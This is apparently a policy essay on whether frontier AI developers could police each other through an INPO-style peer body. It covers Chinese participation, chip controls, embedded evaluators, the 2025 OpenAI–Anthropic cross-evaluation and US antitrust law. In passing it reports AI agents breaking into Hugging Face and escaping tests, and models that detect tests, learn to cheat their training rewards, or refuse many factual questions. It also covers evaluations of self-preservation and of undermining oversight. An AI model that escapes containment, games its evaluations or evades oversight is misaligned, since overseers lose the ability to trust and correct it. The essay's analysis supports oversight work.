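An accident at a Chinese developer could hurt American developers or help them. Nuclear history gives some reason to expect harm, since American utilities lost value after Chernobyl even though they used a different type of reactor. But investors did not clearly punish them after Fukushima.

American utilities could not gain customers from the Chernobyl accident, because no American could have bought electricity from a Soviet power station. A business that runs a DeepSeek model, however, can switch to an American one, and governments might push it to do so. Bluewin writes that the US government had reportedly considered blanket restrictions on powerful Chinese models by the summer of 2026, and that restrictions on open alternatives could strengthen OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An accident involving a Chinese model would make such restrictions easier to justify.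 American developers would then have a financial reason to publicise the danger of Chinese models, and less reason to help make them safer.

A failure at an American developer can also give a Chinese competitor good publicity. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Nvidia used the episode to argue that defenders need open models, and cited GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, as the one that had worked.

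The place and cause of the damage would probably matter more than the developer's nationality. If a Chinese model caused harm only in China, American politicians could present it as a Chinese failure, and American developers might gain. If an agent built on a Chinese model shut down American banks, Congress would be under pressure to restrict all agents, and voters might not care who had trained the model. American developers are therefore hostages to Chinese ones only for some accidents, so $0.3 billion a year may overstate what a Chinese outsider costs each member of an American body.

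### Chinese promises and the US–China dialogue

Chinese developers have made safety promises that resemble American ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release a model that they could not keep within those limits. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Nobody enforces either set of commitments, and such promises may be easy to drop, as Anthropic showed when it gave up its commitment to pause.

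The Chinese government may hold its developers to stricter rules than any of these pledges do. NDTV describes its plans for legal obligations on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Chinese developers would then be under oversight closer to the NRC's than to INPO's. This could also make them slower to join a foreign body, since they would probably need Beijing's approval before letting American engineers inspect their models.

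Chinese state media responded to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by accusing Amodei of using Cold War tactics to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". President Trump said that a slowdown would benefit only China. Both complaints could be reasonable, because they concern different slowdowns. A limit that binds only American companies helps Chinese ones catch up, while a limit on everybody protects whoever is ahead.

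Amodei's plan invited this suspicion, because developers in democratic countries would agree on limits first and their governments would approach authoritarian ones later. WANO, by contrast, had Soviet operators among its founders and held its first meeting in Moscow, so they were not joining a body whose rules operators in rival countries had already written. Cooperation was easier for nuclear operators, though, because they did not compete with one another.

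That month, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and to have a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which used almost the same wording, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

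On 10 November, a week before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted America to keep its lead.

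An incident channel could do part of WANO's work of circulating reports of accidents and near misses. It became more useful in October, when the White House told American companies to disclose their incidents, because a government can only pass on warnings it has received. But the warnings would pass between governments, not developers, and officials might withhold one that embarrassed their country or revealed what its models could do. Exchanging test methods would not give either side the right to see how the other's developers apply them.

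### Chips as a substitute for a licence

Governments might force outsiders to accept inspection by controlling the chips that frontier models need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to gather enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. An international agency would certify each country's regulatory system, and uncertified countries could not import the chips.

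This would recreate much of what made INPO's membership complete. Belfield points out that the largest training runs need huge, expensive and visible data centres, and that only five to ten companies can afford them. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Regulators could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and treat a late reply as a sign that somebody was using them for a secret training run.

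The plan depends on offering chips at least as much as on threatening to withhold them. A Chinese developer that already can't buy the best chips loses nothing by refusing inspection. It might accept inspection in exchange for the chips, but the American government would then be giving its main rival the means to catch up. The rule would be easier to apply to an American or European developer, because it could lose a supply it already has.

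Belfield's argument also assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous computing power. He acknowledges that the argument would be much weaker if better methods let developers do more with fewer chips, or if they learned to spread training across many sites. Control over chips also mainly affects models that developers have yet to train, and would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

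## Whether developers can see and judge each other's practices

AI developers train their models in broadly similar ways, but they see little of how their rivals test and control models before release. The fourth premise of the hostage argument is that members of a shared body can observe and judge each other's practices. Nuclear operators could do both because they had access to each other's plants and had agreed on what to measure there. By December 2026, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company was known to have let in a competitor's engineers.

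### What made reactors comparable

Four manufacturers had built almost all the reactors running in the United States in 1979: Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox. Nearly all these reactors used ordinary water to cool the core. An engineer from one plant could therefore understand most of what went on at another, and the NRC could treat reactors of one make as a group, as it did with Babcock & Wilcox's after Three Mile Island.

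American plants were still much less alike than French ones. Each American utility hired its own architects and builders, so two plants with the same reactor could have different control rooms and piping. In France, a single utility, Électricité de France, ordered reactors in series from one manufacturer, and 34 of them had about the same output and nearly the same design. INPO's record suggests that operators can judge each other without that much uniformity. Uniformity also means that a flaw in one reactor may be present in others. After Électricité de France found cracks in one reactor's pipes in 2021, it had to check others of similar design, and in 2022 it kept about a dozen shut at the same time.

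INPO coped with the differences by measuring the same things at every plant, such as workers' total radiation dose and how often safety systems were ready for use. It counted automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year, so that a plant wouldn't look safer just because it had stood idle for months. It also collected fault reports from all the plants and sent out warnings, which nobody had done effectively after the near-accident at Davis-Besse in 1977. Because a reactor stays in the same place for decades, inspectors could return two years later and check whether its managers had fixed the problems found earlier.

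Many of the people involved had also trained in the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the first nuclear submarine, and the industry employed many other navy veterans. Rees largely credits this background for INPO's methods. An inspector and a plant manager who had both trained in the navy could agree on what a badly run control room looked like before anyone wrote a standard for it.

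### Similar methods, different limits

AI developers have some of this common background. They all train large neural networks to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. Much of the method comes from published research, and staff bring more of it with them when they change employers. Developers also test their models for many of the same dangers, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

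Their written safety policies look alike too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve companies had published a policy by the December 2025 edition. A typical policy lists dangerous capabilities and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model has them.

But the policies set different limits on danger. The test in Meta's 2025 framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which depended on what criminals could already do with other tools. OpenAI's test was whether a model would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The same model could therefore exceed OpenAI's limit but not Meta's. xAI instead set numerical targets for its model, which was to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information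 and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty.

Developers also differ in how they use and release their models. Some use their newest models internally for months before release, and others release open-weight models.

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to judge a competitor's safeguards, mostly from the outside. If it underestimated those safeguards, it could relax its own requirements unnecessarily.

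Mistakes of this kind would be expensive for a joint body that punished its members. In the worked example with lost sales, inspectors who catch one careless member in three need a penalty of $2.1 billion to deter carelessness. If they also wrongly condemn one careful member in ten, being careless raises a member's chance of a penalty by only 23 percentage points instead of 33, so the penalty has to rise to $3 billion. Mistaken penalties would then cost a careful developer $0.3 billion a year on average, which is everything it gains from the agreement. The body could return the money to its members. However, no penalty would deter carelessness if inspectors condemned careful and careless members equally often.

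### What the published scores measure

Two groups outside the industry have tried to score developers on a common scale. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned against building superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a team led by Stanford University researchers, scores how much companies disclose about their models. The table gives results from the December 2025 editions.

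| Developer | Safety grade | Transparency score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 35 |
| Google | C | 41 |
| Meta | D | 31 |
| xAI | D | 14 |
| DeepSeek | D | 32 |
| Alibaba | D− | 26 |

No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is far more capable than people. The average transparency score, over a slightly different set of companies, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, partly because the researchers changed the questions.

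Transparency scores and safety grades measure different things. IBM scored 95 for transparency, but it doesn't train frontier models and may have less to hide. xAI and Meta got the same safety grade, although xAI disclosed less than half as much as Meta. The safety panel relied mainly on public information and companies' survey answers, so a company may get a low grade because it is careless or because it is secretive. INPO's inspectors avoid this problem by visiting the plants.

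A developer that does things differently from its rivals can also disown their failures more easily, as Waymo's chief executive did after the Uber accident in Tempe. The public would have less reason to blame every developer for one accident if their methods had little in common, and the first premise of the hostage argument would then be weaker. Almost identical methods would make that shared blame fair, and would also make standards easy to write. Anthropic could not easily disown the Hugging Face break-in, because its own models had also got out of their tests.

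### What rivals can find out

Any developer can pay to use a rival's released model and measure how often it invents facts or helps with dangerous requests, and how easily users can trick it into ignoring its safeguards. If the rival has published the model's parameters, the developer can also study how the model works internally. The owner of a closed model may run filters and monitors around it that competitors can only guess at from what they block.

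Safety policies and test reports reveal more, but the company decides what goes into them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give an idea of what gets left out. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report, which was all that competitors had.

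Only insiders can see some of the most important facts, including what a model did during training, how employees use it before release, and whether anyone acts on an alarm. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased, so no rival could have tested it beforehand. Outsiders also cannot count the failures. OpenAI published six reports of concerning behaviour in September 2026, but in November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI and Bonta may be counting different things. Nuclear operators avoid this dispute when counting automatic shutdowns because they agreed on a definition long ago.

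### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The closest AI developers have come to peer evaluation was in the early summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on the same day in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

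Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, reported wrongdoing, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse, or could undermine safety tests and human oversight. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) concluded that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially on misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) says that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with abuse more readily than o3 and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

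OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models did well at putting their developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to bypass their safeguards. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong. A joint body would have to decide which behavior is safer. A hospital might prefer the model that declines, but a user who gets no answer may turn to a less reliable source.

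Anthropic had a commercial reason to make OpenAI's models look bad, but it published a finding that two of them were at least as well behaved as its own. This is encouraging because it suggests that rivals can test each other's products fairly, at least when each knows that the other is about to publish too.

The exercise was narrow as an inspection, though. Each company chose its own tests and saw only models that were already on sale, with some safeguards switched off. Neither learned how the other trained its models or used them internally. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results appeared, so some of the findings described products it was already replacing. eWeek quotes Anthropic's team as saying that the science of such tests is "new and far from mature".

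The same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of use. Developers commonly forbid customers from using their models to build competing products, and a safety test can look much like research on a competitor. A shared body would need an agreed exception for testing, because otherwise a member could end an inspection by closing the inspector's account.

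### Why a good test result can mislead

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Test scenarios often feel artificial, and models have become good at detecting this. Volkswagen's engineers designed their diesel software to behave differently during tests, but a model could learn to do so in training without its developer intending or knowing it. An honest company could therefore pass on a false result to its peers.

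Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough. The others are that a model may do harm inside the company long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and stands to gain if developers accept the argument, but it seems to be right about that incident.

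### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them in September 2026, after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information, or the design of the model's neural network. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

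A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows what the main evaluators at both companies were doing and one important limit on each.

| Evaluator | Inside | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and practices | No access to model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
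| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Restricted contact with staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for bad behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

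The embedded assessment pilots at OpenAI are small and short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. The public won't see the unredacted findings, but they will go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, which has authority over the company.

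Sam Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access", and several researchers said OpenAI had not provided it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, said Altman had overpromised and the company was quietly abandoning the commitment. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

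According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest misunderstanding, but an engineer who wants to warn Apollo about a manager may have to rely on the company to confirm the warning. INPO's inspectors also keep what they hear confidential, but other utilities' chief executives learn the plant's rating.

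Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but an evaluator that could one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

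Anthropic has a similar problem with Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

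Both developers also choose who examines them. A nuclear utility can't replace INPO's team with one it prefers or limit the visit to the best-run parts of its plant.

### What Musk and Hassabis proposed

Elon Musk has suggested that the leading AI companies examine each other's new models, talking every few weeks and getting a week or two of early access, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in July 2026 in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The government would step in only if a company flagged a security problem and the developer did nothing about it. Musk doubts that an official who doesn't work at the frontier can tell whether a model is safe to release, an argument similar to Victor's. Early access would go further than the Frontier Model Forum, whose members don't share unreleased models with each other.

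By September, Musk had a more specific version of his proposal, which La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* describes. Each company would let its competitors run a test harness on its models, which is software that gives a model a set of tasks and records what it does. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and "three or four" leading Chinese companies. He compared the present system to marking your own homework and said that his rivals had not accepted his proposal.

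A test harness has the advantage of showing competitors how a model behaves without revealing how its developer trained it. But a rival with two weeks' notice of a strong new model could rush out its own or change its prices. The tests would also come too late for some of the worst risks, because a developer about to release a model might already have used it internally for months. Competitors might disagree about what they found, and a company that is behind has an obvious reason to raise an alarm. Musk's plan has no rule for deciding whose alarm counts.

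Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test frontier models. Developers would submit them up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition for selling a model in the United States. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* reports that the tests would cover cybersecurity threats, biological threats, deceptive behaviour and attempts to get around safety measures. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*, the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the body would set the benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier.

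This would keep rivals from grading each other and would produce a common set of measures, as INPO did. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says foreign developers probably would not submit to American approval, though many would want access to the American market.

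Unlike INPO, which deals mainly with the people who run plants, the proposal deals mainly with models. Hassabis would only encourage companies to keep their internal security strong, vet key staff, and fund safety research. A developer could pass every test in those 30 days even if nobody monitored its agents at night.

### Whether secrecy rules out peer evaluation

Victor expects few companies to lend out key employees or risk their trade secrets, and the events of 2026 mostly support him. Musk's rivals turned down early access, and Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR. Before their agreements took shape, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA. One of Reuters' sources said this is hard to settle because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can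 also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. If a model learns to cheat because of how its developer rewards it in training, an evaluator can't explain the fault without looking at the rewards.

But an inspector could check a good deal without seeing such secrets, including whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, who reads the monitoring alerts, and how quickly someone can stop a training run. INPO's inspectors ask similar questions about procedure. If antitrust law allowed the visit, a competitor's engineer could answer these questions in a week and learn very little of commercial value, so developers have less excuse for refusing this kind of inspection.

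METR, Apollo and Transluce already employ people much like the concerned engineers Victor would hire as inspectors. METR and Apollo have sent teams of six, which is enough for a pilot. Keeping such people up to date may be harder. INPO keeps its knowledge of current practice up to date by borrowing engineers from utilities. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it has assessed. These periods help keep evaluators independent, but they also slow the kind of staff exchange that INPO depends on.

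METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may soon be able to compare two leading rivals without revealing either one's secrets to the other. Developers could judge each other this way, through an agent they both trust. But METR has much wider access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so a worse report on Anthropic might only mean that METR saw more there. METR can publish what it finds, but it has no equivalent of INPO's private meeting of chief executives.

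## What antitrust law allows developers to do together

AI developers in the United States can probably share incident reports, agree on common tests and inspect each other's safeguards without breaking antitrust law, as long as they keep their commercial plans out of it. Agreeing to slow down is much riskier. In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had already agreed to do so. The law is less settled on whether a group of developers can punish a careless member. This is a problem for the hostage argument, because its fifth premise is that the law lets developers police each other, and its second premise may depend on such punishments.

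### Why safety is a weak defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts have read it to forbid only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so a developer that delays a model on its own doesn't break it.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal in themselves, or "per se". They include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers, or restrict output solely to limit competition. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies can't defend it by showing that it had little effect or a good motive.

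Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court limited the arguments companies can make in the second step. The society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, hasty work and make buildings dangerous. The Court ruled against the society without deciding whether that was true. It held that judges must ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition,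 not whether competition is good, and that only Congress can decide that competition is too dangerous in a particular trade.

A pacing agreement rests on much the same argument as the engineers' rule, except that it concerns development time rather than fees. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output, and that a safety justification is unlikely to save it if the court thinks restriction was its only purpose. Courts usually reserve the per se rule for familiar kinds of agreement, so they might weigh this one under the rule of reason, but the developers would still have to name a benefit to competition.

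Developers could argue that some safety agreements benefit their customers. A common test helps customers compare products, and customers may buy more from an industry they trust. But the main reason to slow AI down is to protect people who are not customers, such as the owners of computers that a runaway model might attack. Courts are least willing to weigh benefits to bystanders against harm to competition.

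### Partial shelter for joint work

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits antitrust liability for some joint projects. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and to organisations that set standards. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages.

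Developers could use the Act for joint research, such as how to keep a model from escaping during tests. The Act does not cover a pacing agreement, because it excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, unless the restriction is needed to protect secrets. For standards, the Act's lower damages apply to the organisation that sets the standard, but not to the companies that take part.

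A company can also describe a plan to the DOJ and ask whether it would challenge the plan. The reply, a business review letter, states only what the DOJ intends at the time, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, received a favourable letter in 2000 for a programme in which energy companies would exchange cybersecurity information.

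In 2014 the DOJ and the FTC gave every industry similar reassurance in a joint statement. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the statement covered technical information, such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them, but not prices, customers or strategic plans. A year later Congress went further and exempted the private exchange of cyber-threat information from antitrust law, originally for ten years. Under these measures, AI developers can warn each other about an attack or a flaw in their software. It's less clear that the measures cover a warning that a training method makes models deceptive.

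Developers have less general guidance than they had in 2024. In December of that year, the DOJ and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. The withdrawal did not change the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against it. Under the old guidelines, the agencies would not normally have challenged a research collaboration if at least three independent rivals were capable of similar work. A body that included every frontier developer would not have met that condition, so the withdrawal matters less to its members than to smaller groups.

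The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection, but developers can't use it without the government. The president can sponsor "voluntary agreements" among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chair and find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The federal government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The power might also cover a pacing agreement if officials believed that runaway AI threatened the country.

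### Five activities, from safest to riskiest

The table shows how American courts would probably treat five things that a shared body might do. These predictions are based on cases in other industries, because courts have not yet ruled on any of the five for AI.

| Activity | Probable treatment | What adds risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Lawful | Details of unreleased products or launch dates |
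| Setting common tests | Lawful if the process is fair | Tests designed to keep out a rival's technology |
| Peer evaluation | Lawful with safeguards | Inspectors who carry commercial secrets between rivals |
| Sanctions on a member | Uncertain | Loss of something the member needs to compete |
| A pacing agreement | Unlawful unless the government authorises it | Joint limits on computing power, training or release dates |

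An incident report can explain how a model got past a network filter without revealing when the developer will start selling the model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities since 2025. Since October 2026, the White House has also told developers to disclose their incidents. When a developer publishes a report because the government demands it, competitors can learn from the report without any agreement between them and the developer.

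The usual danger with common tests is that incumbents use safety to exclude a newcomer. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely adopted electrical code. They said plastic was a fire hazard and recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code. The recruits voted plastic down at the association's annual meeting. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a verdict against the steel companies stand.

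Open-weight models are the obvious equivalent in AI. A test that no open-weight model could pass might be justified, because a developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights. But if only sellers of closed models wrote the test, a developer such as Mistral could compare them with the conduit makers. Demis Hassabis's plan to put open-source developers on the board of his proposed standards body would make that complaint harder to sustain.

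Peer evaluation is riskier, because a rival's employee has a personal stake in the result. An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and helped to obtain an official society letter that cast doubt on a competitor's version. The company's salesmen showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. A joint AI body would therefore need to ensure that no inspector is the sole judge of their employer's direct competitor, or hire inspectors who don't work for any developer.

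Using independent inspectors lowers the antitrust risk only if they keep what they learn at one company from the others. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI under separate arrangements. If it told each company when the other planned to release a model, and both then delayed, a court could treat METR as the go-between in a conspiracy. However, METR can tell both companies that a kind of test environment is insecure without creating that risk.

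Whether a group can legally punish a member depends largely on what the member loses. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that a buying cooperative of stationery shops had not automatically broken the law by expelling a member, because the shop might have been able to compete without it. The Court would be stricter with a group that controlled something its members could not do without. In 1961 it let a maker of gas heaters sue after an industry association refused to approve its heater and gas utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them.

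By that standard, an AI body could probably give a member a bad rating, and perhaps keep a deposit the member had agreed to risk. Cutting a developer off from computing power would be far riskier legally. The procedure for imposing a penalty matters too. In 1963 the Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members disconnect a Texas broker's telephone links without telling him why or hearing his side. Requiring evidence, holding a hearing and allowing an appeal would help an AI body in court, and would also reduce mistaken penalties, which make a sanction less effective.

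The difference between a common test and a pacing agreement can be small. Holland & Knight describe one form Amodei's proposal could take, in which a model that reaches a certain level of hacking skill must pass agreed safety checks before its developer goes further. Developers that can continue as soon as their own models pass still compete to pass quickly. If they also agree that nobody will continue for 60 days, they have agreed to restrict competition, even though the purpose is the same.

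### How INPO stayed within the law

INPO has done the first three of these activities for more than forty years without a general antitrust exemption for the nuclear industry. The Atomic Energy Act states that antitrust law applies to nuclear companies, and for decades it required antitrust reviews of companies applying to build reactors. In 1973 the Supreme Court confirmed that regulated electric utilities could be liable under antitrust law. But INPO had political support because the Kemeny commission had recommended that the industry set safety standards and arrange independent evaluations, so officials had little reason to challenge it.

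INPO's early work carried much less antitrust risk because the utilities were monopolies. Households could not switch supplier, so a shared standard for training operators did not reduce their choices. The standards did not restrict output either. American reactors produced power more of the time in the 1980s than in the 1970s.

But INPO kept inspecting plants after almost half of the country's reactors had passed to companies that sold power at market prices. This suggests that monopoly makes such inspections easier but isn't necessary for them. An inspector who visits one of these plants might learn when it will shut for refuelling, which could affect the price of electricity. INPO can judge how well the plant maintains its valves without telling other sellers that date. AI developers would find it harder to keep commercial information out of safety inspections, because an inspector must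 judge a model's capabilities, which are also what a rival most wants to know.

INPO is a less useful precedent for sanctions. It has never suspended a member, so no court has had to decide whether antitrust law allows it to. The most severe penalties come from the insurer and the NRC, which decide independently. INPO's usual punishment is a bad rating, which would be among the easiest sanctions for an AI body to defend under antitrust law.

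FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, can fine and expel its members with much less risk of antitrust suits than an unsupervised industry body would face, because a federal agency supervises it under laws that courts have treated as displacing antitrust law. If the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning gave itself the same powers, it would lack the federal supervision that makes them lawful for FINRA.

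### What carmakers did with technical talks

The best reason to distrust safety talks between competitors comes from the car industry, where companies have twice faced charges of agreeing to pollute more than they had to. In 1969 the US government accused the main American manufacturers of conspiring since 1953 to delay smog-reducing equipment. The manufacturers settled without admitting the charge.

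The European case is better documented. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust with a urea solution. They coordinated the size of the urea tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. This assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

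The carmakers had not fixed prices. Theirs was the first cartel the European Commission had punished solely for restricting technical development, which a pacing agreement would also do. The carmakers agreed to do less for the public than they could, whereas AI developers say they would slow down for the public's benefit. The moral difference is large, but an outsider may struggle to tell which kind of agreement has been made. A shared minimum standard for AI safety could become a maximum if every member knew that no rival would exceed it.

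The Commission objected to only some of what the engineers had discussed. It told the companies they could, for instance, standardise the opening through which drivers refilled the tank. The same people can thus cooperate both lawfully and unlawfully in the same series of meetings.

European law leaves slightly more room than American law for benefits other than competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring real technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefits, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in the market. A joint safety test could meet all four, but a slowdown that included every leading developer would probably fail the last. American companies that sell in Europe would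 have to satisfy both systems, since a waiver from the US government would not bind the European Commission.

Officials can also use antitrust law against companies that agree to do better than the law requires. In 2019 the DOJ investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they accepted stricter emissions limits from California than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the investigation in February 2020 without taking action. AI developers that promised restraint together could face a similar investigation if an administration disliked the promise.

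### Whether developers need a waiver

In a September essay, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between developers "or at least enable" their discussions. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

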